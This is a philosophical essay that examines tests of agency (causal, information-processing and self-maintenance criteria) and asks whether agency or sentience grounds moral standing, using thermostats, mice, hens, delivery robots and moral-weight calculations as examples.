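These replies exclude stones that fear ruin and walls that run word processors, but they leave some cases open, such as the intact thermostat and the gate. If agency brings moral standing, and the thermostat's agency depends on our standard of adaptivity, then we seem to decide whether the thermostat is a moral subject. That is odd, because a moral subject is supposed to matter for its own sake, not because of how someone chooses to describe it.

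Brian Tomasik accepts something like this result. He is an anti-realist about such questions and thinks that once we know how a thermostat works, there is no hidden fact about whether it really has preferences. We still have to decide how much we care about systems like it, and two people can decide differently without either being wrong about the physics. On this view, when Tomasik puts one shivering mouse ahead of ten million thermostats, he is making a considered judgement about what to care about, not estimating an unknown quantity.

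Anti-realism explains why people can agree on everything a thermostat does and still argue about whether it is an agent. But it also limits moral criticism. If a society knows all the facts and consistently uses a frame that leaves out hens, an anti-realist can condemn it only by appealing to values the society doesn't share, whereas a realist can say the society is mistaken about hens.

Realists can defend this in at least two ways. They can look for an internal property that makes something an agent regardless of our frame, as Kagan and colleagues do. Or they can grant that agency depends on a frame and base moral standing on sentience instead, since whether a mouse is in pain doesn't seem to depend on our standard of adaptivity. The second defence is weaker if sentience consists in carrying out the right computation, because the problem of the gate then returns.

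Both sides should reject the inference that whatever depends on a frame is arbitrary. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, so whether a bar is poisonous depends on who eats it. A vet with a sick dog still has no choice about which standard to use, because the question is what harms the dog. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls the choices in a frame arbitrary, but it also asks which principles for selecting frames are defensible and mentions predictive power as a candidate. The paper doesn't show that no good principle exists.

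Predictive power is a doubtful principle for ethics, though. A farmer may predict a hen's growth very well from her feed and age, and adding her goals might hardly improve the forecast, but frustrating those goals could still be bad for her. Ethics needs a frame that captures what can go well or badly for the thing itself, and people who disagree about what gives something moral standing will also disagree about that frame.

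We can at least prevent people from picking a frame to suit their interests by requiring them to apply it to everyone. Someone might exclude hens by counting only goals that a creature can revise in response to argument, but this also excludes infants. Very permissive frames include too much. niplav points out that evolution may be enough like an agent to qualify, yet we don't seem obliged to spend our resources on copying large amounts of DNA. Tests like these narrow the choice considerably. Nearly any frame that passes them will count a fox as an agent, but not the broken thermostat taken alone.

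Whether the intact thermostat matters remains in dispute, but the realist and the anti-realist may end up making similar calculations. The realist may assign a small probability that it matters, and the anti-realist may decide to care about it a little. Either way, these small values can add up across many thermostats. Tomasik's judgement about the mouse commits him to giving each thwarted thermostat less than a ten-millionth of the weight of the mouse's shivering. A realist who gave each thermostat a one-in-a-million chance of mattering as much as the mouse would have to prioritise the thermostats over the mouse, because ten million of them would count, on average, for as much as ten mice.

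## Tests that look at causes and internal processing

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat that turns on a heater when the room gets cold would not adapt in this way. If an electrician rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would leave it running as the room got colder, while a person operating the same switch would soon turn it off.

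Chalmers's reply to Putnam also depended on what a system would have done, but he varied the system's states and inputs, and a thermostat responds correctly to those. Kenton and colleagues instead vary the effects of the system's outputs. They also discuss a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. One of their objections to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices is that a method that considers only what a system actually does might take the rock for an agent that wants to stop the water. The rock fails the causal test because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

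### A mouse on the ice

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can aim left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aims with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Three ordinary variables describe a single run: D is the direction the mouse aims, X is where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. D affects X, and X affects U.

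Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes:

- M_D is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction.
- M_X is how slippery the ice is.
- M_U is where the cheese tends to be.

If the mouse aims right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens if we change the ice or the cheese.

| Chance of ending up where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Gets the cheese if it aims right | Gets the cheese if it aims left |
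|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about a change. We could put it on the grid many times under the same conditions, let it learn, and record the rule it settles on.

The first step of the discovery procedure is to draw a causal graph. We hold every variable fixed except two, change one of those, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other changes too. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. Changing the ice also changes the rule, so there is another from M_X to M_D. There are no arrows back, because a new rule for the mouse doesn't change the ice or where the cheese tends to be.

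The next step is to separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms "terminal" if it remains when we stop the first variable from affecting anything further along, but disappears when we do the same to the second.

- The arrow from M_U to M_D passes both. Nothing comes after U, so there is nothing to cut off, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. If we then stop D from affecting X, aiming becomes pointless, and the mouse no longer responds.
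- The arrow from M_X to M_D fails the first check. If the mouse's chance of cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice.

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. So D is a decision, U is the utility it serves, and X is only a means. If someone is saving for a house, MacDermott and colleagues' score could make her look at least as devoted to the money as to the house. With this test, we would break the link between the money and the house and see whether she still cared about the money.

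The proof that this procedure gives the right answer assumes that agents choose optimally in every altered situation and break ties in a fixed order, so that they never change their rule without a reason. It also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading in. The proof therefore shows that the procedure finds the agents if only agents adapt in this way, but it doesn't show that this condition holds. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker assumptions the procedure may produce false positives.

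### Whose decision is it?

The thermostat fails the test, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They reason similarly about neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and engineers often freeze them afterwards. A frozen network that learned from rewards will usually behave the same way even if its actions start to have different effects, so it is generally not an agent by this definition. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different network if the actions had had those effects during training.

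This makes sense for predicting dangerous behaviour, which interests Kenton and colleagues, but it is less helpful for finding moral subjects. Including the thermostat's designers adds nobody, because they were already on Harsanyi's list. A moth that keeps flying into a hot lamp fails the test for its whole life, but natural selection might eventually produce moths that avoid lamps, so the moth together with its evolutionary history may well pass. The goal we would then find is something like leaving offspring, which need not be what is good for the moth. Oesterheld's hypothetical chooser had the same trouble with chickens, whose bodies fit the breeder's goal better than the chickens' own goals.

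The result also depends on which variables we include. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds the thermometer, and its readings are then correct or incorrect.

| Variables in the model | Decision | What the decision is for |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
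| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | A certain kind of thermometer |

This happens because leaving out a variable changes what the others stand for. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism includes everything that led to the thermometer being built that way, so it responds when we change the scale for measuring temperature. *Discovering Agents* itself describes the choice of variables as a frame, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses this as evidence for its general thesis that agency depends on the frame.

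I don't think the three rows contradict each other, since each fairly describes the designer's work at some level of detail. But the second row labels the thermometer as a decision, though the thermometer decides nothing. The label means that somebody chose it, and the model contains no variable for whoever did. So the procedure can find decisions and their purposes without finding the physical object that makes them, which we need for a list of moral subjects.

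The choice of variables can also change the number of agents the procedure finds. A common design for learning programs has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The procedure counts them as two agents if the variables are detailed and as one if they are coarser. It also merges a human and a robot assistant into one agent if they share the same goal, an error that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct.

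If we chose the most detailed variables on Oesterheld's grid, we would find no agents. Every cell follows Conway's rule whatever happens elsewhere, so changing the rule for one cell would not change the rule for any other. There would be no arrows between mechanisms, even in a huge pattern that played chess and adapted to its opponent. To find the chess player, we would need variables such as "the next move", and someone would have to work out which cells they describe.

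### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour can mislead us about what happens inside a system, so they classify systems by what they do to the information they receive. I is the input, R is the response, and ε is random error. In Class I, the response is the input multiplied by a gain α:

R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

The gain can change over time, but not because of the input. Apart from the error, anyone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the response. The paper's examples include simple reflexes and Rube Goldberg machines, however complicated. In Class II, a fixed operation T transforms the input in a way that we can't reverse:

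R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

These systems can also have a memory, though it has no symbol of its own here and has to be part of how T works. In Class III, the system's own responses change the operation, following an update rule G:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_t+1 = G(T_t, R_t)

Kagan and colleagues claim that a system must be in Class III to have agency, but not that every Class III system has it.

Three simulated devices illustrate the classes. The first is a "thermostatic switch". The second is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. The third is a memristor that also keeps slow averages of its own activity and uses them to adjust the strength and baseline of its input. When the input jumped back and forth between a positive and a negative value, the switch followed instantly and the memristor responded gradually, with traces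 of earlier inputs. The third device did this too, but its responses also drifted from one cycle to the next. When the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, the ordinary memristor settled to a constant gain, while the adaptive one amplified the signal more and more.

These measurements distinguish the devices, but the devices were built to fit the three definitions. The measurements show that we could detect a change of rule in a simple circuit, but they provide no evidence that agency requires such a change.

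Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently. The gap between the temperatures at which a bang-bang thermostat switches on and off may explain why they put it in Class II, but not why they put simple on/off thermostats in Class I. A simple thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on at both 12 and 19 degrees, so we can't recover the temperature from its response. The paper also lists applying a threshold as something a Class II operation can do. The simplest thermostat therefore belongs in Class II by the paper's own equations, although it has no memory.

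The simulated switch doesn't help, because it is closer to a timer than to a thermostat. Its gain alternates between two values on a fixed schedule, whatever the input. The conclusion that ordinary thermostats lack agency still holds, since neither class meets the proposed condition.

The line between Class II and Class III matters more, and it also depends on how we describe the system. Imagine a hearing aid that multiplies each sound by a gain and halves the gain whenever its output is above 1. If the gain starts at 1 and the input is always 4, the outputs are 4, 2, 1, 1 and so on. We can call the gain part of the rule, in which case the hearing aid's own activity changes its rule, as in Class III. Or we can call the gain a stored number and say that the rule is always "multiply, then halve the gain if the output was above 1". This is a fixed rule with a memory, as in Class II. (If you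 think a hearing aid must lose information to qualify, let it ignore very quiet sounds.)

Kagan and colleagues use the second kind of description for the ordinary memristor. Its resistance changes with its history, but they say its operation is fixed because the equations and their constants stay the same. The adaptive memristor's equations also stay the same, so we could treat its slow averages as more memory and put it in Class II. Any system that obeys fixed physical laws can be described in a similar way, so a change of rule has to mean a change at some chosen level of description.

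Class III also includes things that nobody would call agents. A stone rolling down a rough slope loses its corners, and its new shape affects how it rolls when something next pushes it, so its responses have changed the rule that governs them. This is not a problem if adaptivity is only necessary for agency, but Kagan and colleagues also say that adaptivity in this sense can count as "a minimal expression of agency". That seems too generous, since the stone could then count as minimally agentive.

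They are more careful about ethics. They think moral status generally requires consciousness, so only conscious agency would confer it, and a system could have a high degree of agency without moral status. They say Class III processing is "likely" to be necessary for the relevant capacities, which include directing one's own life and having a lasting concept of oneself. We could therefore use the classes to rule out candidate moral subjects, but not to confirm any. Even ruling them out is risky, because we would wrongly exclude any creature that could feel pain without being able to change its rules.

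### Norms from self-maintenance

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) defines agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself as a result. For example, a fox sustains the processes that make up its body by eating, and eventually dies if it finds no food, whereas a chess program continues to exist even if it loses every game. The definition requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

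Individuality means that the system itself sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp count as one "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents must define themselves, because if an observer had to draw the boundary around every agent, another observer would have to draw the boundary around the first, and so on forever. This argument gives us a reason to hope that some things define themselves, but not a way to recognise them in a grid of cells. Beer's self-producing networks are one attempt at recognising them, and even a blinker would meet his condition.

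Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. One possible test is whether the agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and steers with slight wing movements, and gliding still seems to be something it does. Another is whether changes inside the system statistically precede changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt this test, partly because such measures usually assume that the patterns in the data are stable over time and close to linear.

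Normativity means that the agent regulates its activity by its own norms. The fox's survival depends on what it does, so some actions are better for it than others by a standard that nobody else set. A glider also produces the next stage of its own cycle, but it does nothing to avoid the collisions that destroy it, so it would presumably not meet this condition.

Of the tests so far, this one comes closest to what ethics needs, because under it things can go well or badly for the system itself. But upkeep is a poor guide to some interests. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies, and a person on hunger strike may care about her cause more than her survival. If their norms came only from maintaining their own bodies, both would count as failing at what matters to them. We could widen "upkeep" to include maintaining a habit or a way of life, but then it is less clear why a robot's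 habits shouldn't count.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports McGregor's further criticism that the three conditions are hard to express mathematically. This is a practical drawback for anyone who wants to apply them to a grid. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour from outside, as McGregor prefers, doesn't explain what starts an action.

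#### Does this exclude machines by definition?

The definition doesn't explicitly limit agency to living things. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their three conditions don't mention being alive. A colony of robots might meet the conditions if it mined its own ore, made its own spare parts and broke down when it did this badly.

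Barandiaran and colleagues don't think a robot gets an identity of its own from having its parts bolted together or from doing something we find useful, which are our usual reasons for calling it an agent. Such an identity isn't easy to add, either. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) considers a software agent on a public blockchain, a record shared by many computers. A pair of cryptographic keys gives the agent a lasting identity, but only "by declaration". Making the agent stop under certain conditions doesn't give it norms of its own either, because it doesn't produce the organisation that those conditions protect.

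So the definition allows for machines but excludes nearly all existing ones because they don't make or maintain themselves. Whether that is a good reason depends on why self-maintenance should matter. A robot that doesn't maintain itself might still learn to pursue something its designers never intended. The view that nothing is good or bad for this robot unless its existence is at stake is a substantive claim about interests, and someone who ties interests to preferences or experiences will want an argument for it.

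### A stone, a frozen network and a learning robot

If someone swaps the wires to the wheels on three delivery robots that follow the same route, the command "left" will turn each robot right.

- Robot A has a frozen network that trained with only one wiring. It drives into the same hedge every morning.
- Robot B also has a frozen network, but the wiring changed often during its training, and the network receives a record of its latest moves and their results. After two wrong turns, it steers correctly.
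- Robot C is still learning. Its weights change after each success or failure, and within a week it has adapted.

Robot C resembles the robotic grippers described in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). They update their policies and can partly compensate when a gripper becomes less responsive.

| System | Causal test | Information class | Self-maintenance |
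|---|---|---|---|
| Stone that wears down as it rolls | Fails | III, on a literal reading | Fails |
| Robot A | Fails | II | Fails |
| Robot B | Depends on what its policy is | II | Fails |
| Robot C | Passes | III | Fails |

Robot B is the hard case for the causal test. Its full rule for choosing a move from the record and its position hasn't changed. But the moves it makes at each corner have changed, because its actions had new effects. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because we usually adapt once someone informs us of such changes. A person who reads a note about the wiring may adapt without changing her full rule for responding to notes. If her adaptation counts, it seems B's should too. A frozen network can therefore pass or fail the test, depending on what its training prepared it for and on what we call its policy.

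The information classes give a different result for B, because the way it processes its record never changes. Even this result is uncertain, because Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, under Class III. If B's network were recurrent, the list would put it in Class III, but with frozen weights it would have a changing state and a fixed rule, like the ordinary memristor.

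All three robots fail the self-maintenance test, since none of them makes its own body or sets its own norms. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are agents partly for this reason, and add that such a model isn't directly affected by its own activity. This second point fits A better than C, whose activity does change its weights. The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple protocells can be agents, but a protocell that regulated its ion pumping by a fixed rule would fail the causal test, because it would keep pumping even if this began to poison it.

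Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal from autonomy in generating goals. Robot C has some autonomy of the first kind, which the causal test detects. The self-maintenance test requires something closer to the second kind. Ohmura and colleagues divide agency more finely, into pursuing goals, switching between them, generating them, and determining one's own acts in the sense that matters for free will.

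Suppose engineers switch off C's learning at noon. If C has nothing new to learn on its route, it makes the same moves that afternoon as it would have made with learning on. Yet it passes the causal test before noon and may fail it afterwards, and it drops from Class III to Class II. This is fine as a description of what C can do, but if moral standing depended on either test, the engineers could end C's standing without changing anything it did or underwent that day.

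## Whether agency is enough for moral standing, and in what degree

Most people would want to know whether a robot feels anything before asking whether engineers could end its moral standing by switching off its learning. They would say that if it feels nothing, nothing that happens to it matters to it, and tests of agency measure the wrong thing.

### The case for requiring sentience

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that we should ask whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, treats sentience as the only defensible limit to our concern for the interests of others. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, calls this view the Sentience Principle: all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration.

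The main argument that only sentient beings have moral standing is that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that has no point of view. A drought ruins a field, but unless the field feels something, the drought is bad only for the farmer and the mice. The claim that all sentient beings have moral standing is less controversial. Sebo writes in *Moral Circle Explosion* that philosophers increasingly accept it, because a stricter requirement, such as advanced reasoning, would also exclude many humans.

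Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum both start from agency but limit their theories to sentient creatures. Korsgaard's Kantian theory is about creatures that choose what is good for them, and Nussbaum thinks injustice is wrongly thwarting a creature's significant striving. Godfrey-Smith asks whether anything in the idea of agency justifies the limit to sentient creatures.

He doubts it because of cases like the evening primrose. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee to these plants, the flowers made sweeter nectar within three minutes, probably because this attracts pollinators. They did not respond to higher-pitched sounds. Godfrey-Smith thinks plants feel nothing, but that the primrose is still seeking its own good by tracking what goes on around it. Nussbaum contrasts felt perception with merely mechanical reactions, and the primrose doesn't fit either category well.

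Godfrey-Smith still thinks agency doesn't matter morally without sentience, though he thinks it matters a great deal in complex beings like us, and not only because of how it feels. In his view, we discover which creatures are sentient but decide which ones to give moral consideration. Our respect for autonomy developed in human social life, and we have less reason to extend it to a creature the less its agency resembles ours.

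He admits that this view is not very systematic. If thwarting someone's plans is bad apart from how it feels, it's odd that it should stop being bad once we take the feeling away. But something can be a precondition for value without being the whole of it. Fertilizer, for example, makes a big difference to a field, but only if there is seed in it. Sentience could be like the seed, though the analogy shows only that the view is coherent, not that it is right.

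### Agency with and without feeling

Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that agency is both necessary and sufficient for moral standing. By agency he means the capacity to act on motivating reasons, even without reflecting on them. We object to being killed, imprisoned or force-fed because they undermine our agency, and Wilcox thinks animals have the same kind of claim against such treatment. His theory can easily explain what is wrong with keeping a hen in a comfortable cage, whereas a theory that only counts pain may give little reason to object to it.

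But Wilcox's agents also have conscious experience, and he argues that every sentient being is an agent. So he and Singer agree that a dog matters and disagree mostly about why. Robot C, the delivery robot that kept learning, would not have moral standing under either theory if it felt nothing.

Tomasik goes further and finds it plausible that either consciousness or agency could qualify an organism for moral consideration, although he isn't sure that he should value agency in itself. He argues from the Golden Rule. He cares about reducing suffering in the world, and he wants other people to help him do that. If they cared only about his happiness, they could erase this concern from his brain and keep him happy with drugs. If we should respect people's goals and not just their feelings, perhaps we should also respect the goals of an agent without feelings.

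A friend of Tomasik's objected that something that produces no feeling is worth no more than a rock. Tomasik answered that the agent's goals are valuable to the agent, even if they aren't to the friend. This answer assumes what the friend doubts, which is that there is anyone for the goals to be valuable to. The Golden Rule is about how to treat others, so we can't apply it until we know who the others are.

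A better argument starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcans", imaginary beings that are conscious and about as complex as people but feel no pleasure or pain. If it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan for convenience, moral standing doesn't require feeling pleasure or pain. The most natural explanation is that killing the Vulcan would thwart its plans, but then it's unclear what its consciousness adds. One could reply that consciousness of any kind is enough for moral standing. Godfrey-Smith doubts the example, at least for beings that behave so much like us.

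Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, argues that if materialism about the mind is true, conscious experience probably has no special moral significance. If experience is just some physical or functional property of brains, there may be no fact about which of several overlapping properties it is. We also think experience matters so much largely because of how it appears in introspection, which a materialist has reason to distrust. Kammerer suggests that ethics could be based on desires instead.

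But desires have similar problems. It is also vague which states count as desires, as we saw with the thermostat, and our own desires seem important to us largely because we feel hunger, fear and attraction. So Kammerer's argument may count against both foundations. Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience, and Kammerer stands by the original argument in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

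In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) makes the more modest claim that mental states can contribute a lot to moral standing even if they may not be conscious. If so, we could make progress on how to treat insects without first settling whether they have experiences.

None of this justifies replacing questions about feeling with tests of behaviour. Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* opens with the case of the patient Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious and kept her intubated without sedation for months. A patient who can't move shows no behaviour to test. Wilcox could still count her as an agent, since he treats agency as a capacity, but we would have to look for that capacity in her brain.

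### Living things and artefacts

Some philosophers think an organism can have moral standing without experiences or desires. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, report Paul Taylor's view that all living organisms have "conation", an innate inclination to continue to exist, expand and enhance themselves. This would give an oak interests in water and light. The best argument for this kind of view, described by Sebo, is that consciousness is only one of many tools that evolved to meet biological needs. On this argument, there is no obvious reason why the feelings that help a fox meet its needs should matter more than the tools an oak uses to meet its own.

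One answer is that feelings matter in themselves, whatever they evolved for. Pain may have evolved to protect our bodies, but a pain that protects nothing is still bad. The view that something can have interests without feelings also faces a problem with artefacts. An oak's roots grow towards water because earlier oaks whose roots did this had more offspring, and a thermostat turns on the heating because engineers chose a design that does. If the oak has interests even though it feels nothing, we need a reason to deny them to the thermostat.

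Saying that the thermostat's goal belongs to its designers doesn't clearly separate it from plants, because breeders designed modern wheat in much the same way, and a defender of plants would hardly deny that wheat has interests of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues' self-maintenance test separates them better, because wheat builds and repairs itself and a thermostat doesn't. But a colony of robots could also pass this test, and if that is enough for moral standing, then being alive in the ordinary sense isn't required. Owe and colleagues suggest that artificial organisms, if we could make them, might value their own lives in the way that the philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks natural ones do.

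One can also consistently accept that thermostats have interests, as Tomasik does, though he gives those interests extremely little weight. The artefact problem therefore doesn't refute the view that goals of any kind are enough for moral standing. But it does mean that anyone who grants moral standing to oaks must either grant it to some machines or explain what is special about self-maintenance.

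### Sentience needs a physical criterion too

Oesterheld avoided sentience partly because it is hard to define for physical systems, but people who think only sentience matters still have to find it in the same world. A complete list of cells and their states doesn't include pains, so they need a rule of the form "any structure with property F has experiences" and have to say what F is.

F could be a pattern of behaviour. Birch gives particular weight to evidence that an animal compares risks and opportunities. Hermit crabs, for instance, weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, presumably without feeling anything.

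F could also be an anatomical feature. Birch counts adult insects as serious candidates because they have a brain structure called the central complex, and leaves out larvae because theirs isn't fully developed. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that more popular theories are based on how neural elements are connected, not on whether a particular region is present. An anatomical criterion also has nothing to apply to in the Game of Life, which has no brain anatomy.

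A criterion that applies in every possible world would probably have to be based on what a system's parts do. Following Rosa Cao, Godfrey-Smith points out that we can describe what parts do in more or less detail. Suppose we replaced someone's neurons with artificial parts. The new system might still avoid damage and complain of pain, but lack the large-scale electrical rhythms of a living brain. Whether it has the same functional properties as the original brain depends on the level of detail we choose. Other theories, such as integrated information theory, are based on how a system's parts affect one another as a whole, but they still require us to say what the parts are.

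The choice of a frame comes up again for sentience. A realist can at least say that one choice is correct, because the creature either hurts or doesn't, and each of us knows our own case firsthand. But this doesn't help us find the correct choice for a creature, or a grid, that is very unlike us.

### Happiness as believing that you got what you want

Oesterheld tried to build a criterion for happiness from the tools he already had. He started from attitudinal hedonism, the view that how happy you are depends on how far you believe your preferences to be fulfilled. He adapted his earlier formula so that the hedonic welfare of a structure a at step i is

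H_a@i = Σ_u P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a]

P(u | a@i) is still the probability that the structure's goal is u. But E[u(h) | a] replaces u(h), the actual value of the history. It is the average value of u we should expect if we knew only that the history contains a. The idea is that a brain normally gets into a given state by learning something. If brains in that state usually occur in histories where the forests are burning, someone with such a brain probably believes that the forests are burning, even if she is wrong. The formula doesn't assume that the structure knows which step it is at.

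His example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read books, looked at statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her memories of all this suggest that the environment is in poor condition. She is therefore unhappy according to the formula.

Suppose there is a probability of 0.9 that Anna's goal is u, which runs from 0 for a ruined environment to 1 for a thriving one, and a probability of 0.1 that she is indifferent, which contributes 0. If the environment is actually at 0.7 but her memories point to 0.2, her welfare is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 under the preference formula and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under the hedonic one. Secretly saving a forest would raise her welfare only under the preference formula, while cheerful false memories would raise only the hedonic value. Tomasik would hate to be given such memories, but a hedonist may think they would make Anna's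 life better.

Oesterheld admits several flaws in the formula:

- It uses everything that we could in principle infer from Anna's body, but Anna can't consult her whole body. If she wanted to live long and had an undiscovered tumour, the formula would count her as already upset about it.
- It assumes that people draw the right conclusions from what they know. Bob, who overrates his driving, is happier than the formula says.
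- It gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones. Winning the lottery makes people much happier at first, but knowing that they are rich makes them only slightly happier in the long run.

Oesterheld suggests giving more weight to recent changes in belief, but we would then have to decide which earlier structure was the same person, which is also a hard problem. We could instead give more weight to what Anna is thinking about now, but that requires knowing which algorithm her brain is running, which raises the problem of Putnam's rock again. Oesterheld also mentions a definition of happiness for learning programs, based on whether rewards exceed expectations, but in such programs someone has already labelled the reward system.

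The formula also doesn't solve the problem of empty space. If we attribute to a blank patch of cells a preference for being blank, its state is good evidence that the preference is satisfied, so the patch would count as happy as well as satisfied. Tree rings likewise record past droughts, so if we attribute to a tree a preference for rain, it would count as disappointed about them. The formula measures what we could learn from a structure, and we can learn a lot from things that feel nothing. Oesterheld himself says that attitudinal hedonism probably doesn't fully capture well-being.

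The formula does fit pain asymbolia, though. People with this condition feel pain but don't find it unpleasant, and Tomasik thinks their pain isn't very bad. If he is right, ordinary pain is bad partly because we want it to stop. The kind of sentience that matters morally may then involve preferences, even if preferences can exist without sentience.

### A chance of mattering and a degree of mattering

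Suppose we give beetles a weight of 0.1, where a human has a weight of 1. This could mean that there is a one-in-ten chance that a beetle matters as much as a human, and that otherwise it doesn't matter at all. Or it could mean that a beetle certainly matters, but only a tenth as much. The average is the same in both cases, but a lot else is different. Consider a million beetles, which are similar enough that either all of them matter or none do:

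| | One-in-ten chance of full weight | Certain weight of a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that the total is 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Highest possible total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Total after a study that settles the facts | 0 or 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If the weight reflects our uncertainty about whether beetles have moral standing, research on beetles is very valuable, and people who dislike gambling on small chances may want to give beetles less weight than the average suggests. Neither is true if the weight reflects a degree of moral standing. The two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, Godfrey-Smith suggests that beings that are "more clearly sentient" have interests more worthy of consideration, which could mean that we are surer they are sentient or that they have more sentience. He means the second, since he thinks sentience itself comes in degrees.

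None of the earlier test scores is a moral weight. Orseau and colleagues' probability measures our uncertainty, and MacDermott and colleagues' score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. Everitt and colleagues' score compares a system with its own abilities, so a simple device that always does its best gets a perfect score, higher than a distracted person's. In Oesterheld's formula, P(u | a@i) has to be a weight even though it looks like a probability, because he thinks there is no true goal to be uncertain about.

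To assign moral weight using a test for agency, we also need a view about whether agency is enough for moral standing. Sebo believes that only sentient beings have moral standing, but thinks he should still give some consideration to non-sentient living things because he might be wrong. He distinguishes this moral uncertainty from empirical uncertainty about which beings are sentient.

We can combine the two for a robot. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it is sentient, a 60% chance that it is an agent and a 10% chance that agency alone is enough for moral standing. If sentience is certainly enough and the three questions are independent, the chance that the robot matters is

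1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.079

This is almost four times the chance that the robot is sentient. Most of it comes from the 10%, which no test of the robot could change. It also doesn't measure how much the robot matters, if it matters at all.

### Do some subjects count for more?

Singer thinks that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. On his view, we may have reason to save an elephant rather than a mouse if the elephant can suffer more, but the same amount of suffering is equally bad in either. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees. Sebo reports Kagan's argument that if moral standing is based on sentience or agency, and that basis comes in degrees, then moral status can come in degrees too. The elephant's suffering would then matter more than an equal amount of the mouse's.

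Suppose that an elephant would suffer 10 units and a mouse 2. Singer would count the elephant's suffering as five times as important. If the mouse also had half the elephant's status, Shelly Kagan would count the elephant's suffering as ten times as important. Sebo calls this "a kind of double counting", since the elephant's greater capacities increase both how much it suffers and how much each unit of that suffering matters. One could reply that suffering and status depend on different capacities. An elephant might feel a burn only as intensely as a mouse does and still have a higher status because of its richer agency.

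However, moral status doesn't have to come in degrees just because agency does. People who pass a driving test with different scores all get the same licence. Graded status could also rank some humans above others, because humans differ in how well they plan and reason. Anyone who wants to avoid this ranking must identify a point beyond which more agency brings no more status, and explain why that point isn't at a mouse's level of agency.

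### Thresholds and precaution

Tomasik allows that we could ignore anything below a certain degree of moral standing, which would exclude thermostats because they are too simple. Sebo describes a threshold on probability, which would exclude beings that are very unlikely to matter. Sebo suggests considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, while giving priority to those more likely to matter.

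Both kinds of threshold treat nearly identical cases very differently. If the limit is one in a thousand, a worm with a chance of 0.00101 counts and one with a chance of 0.00099 doesn't, though we could never estimate such chances so precisely. A threshold applied to each individual also ignores how many individuals there are.

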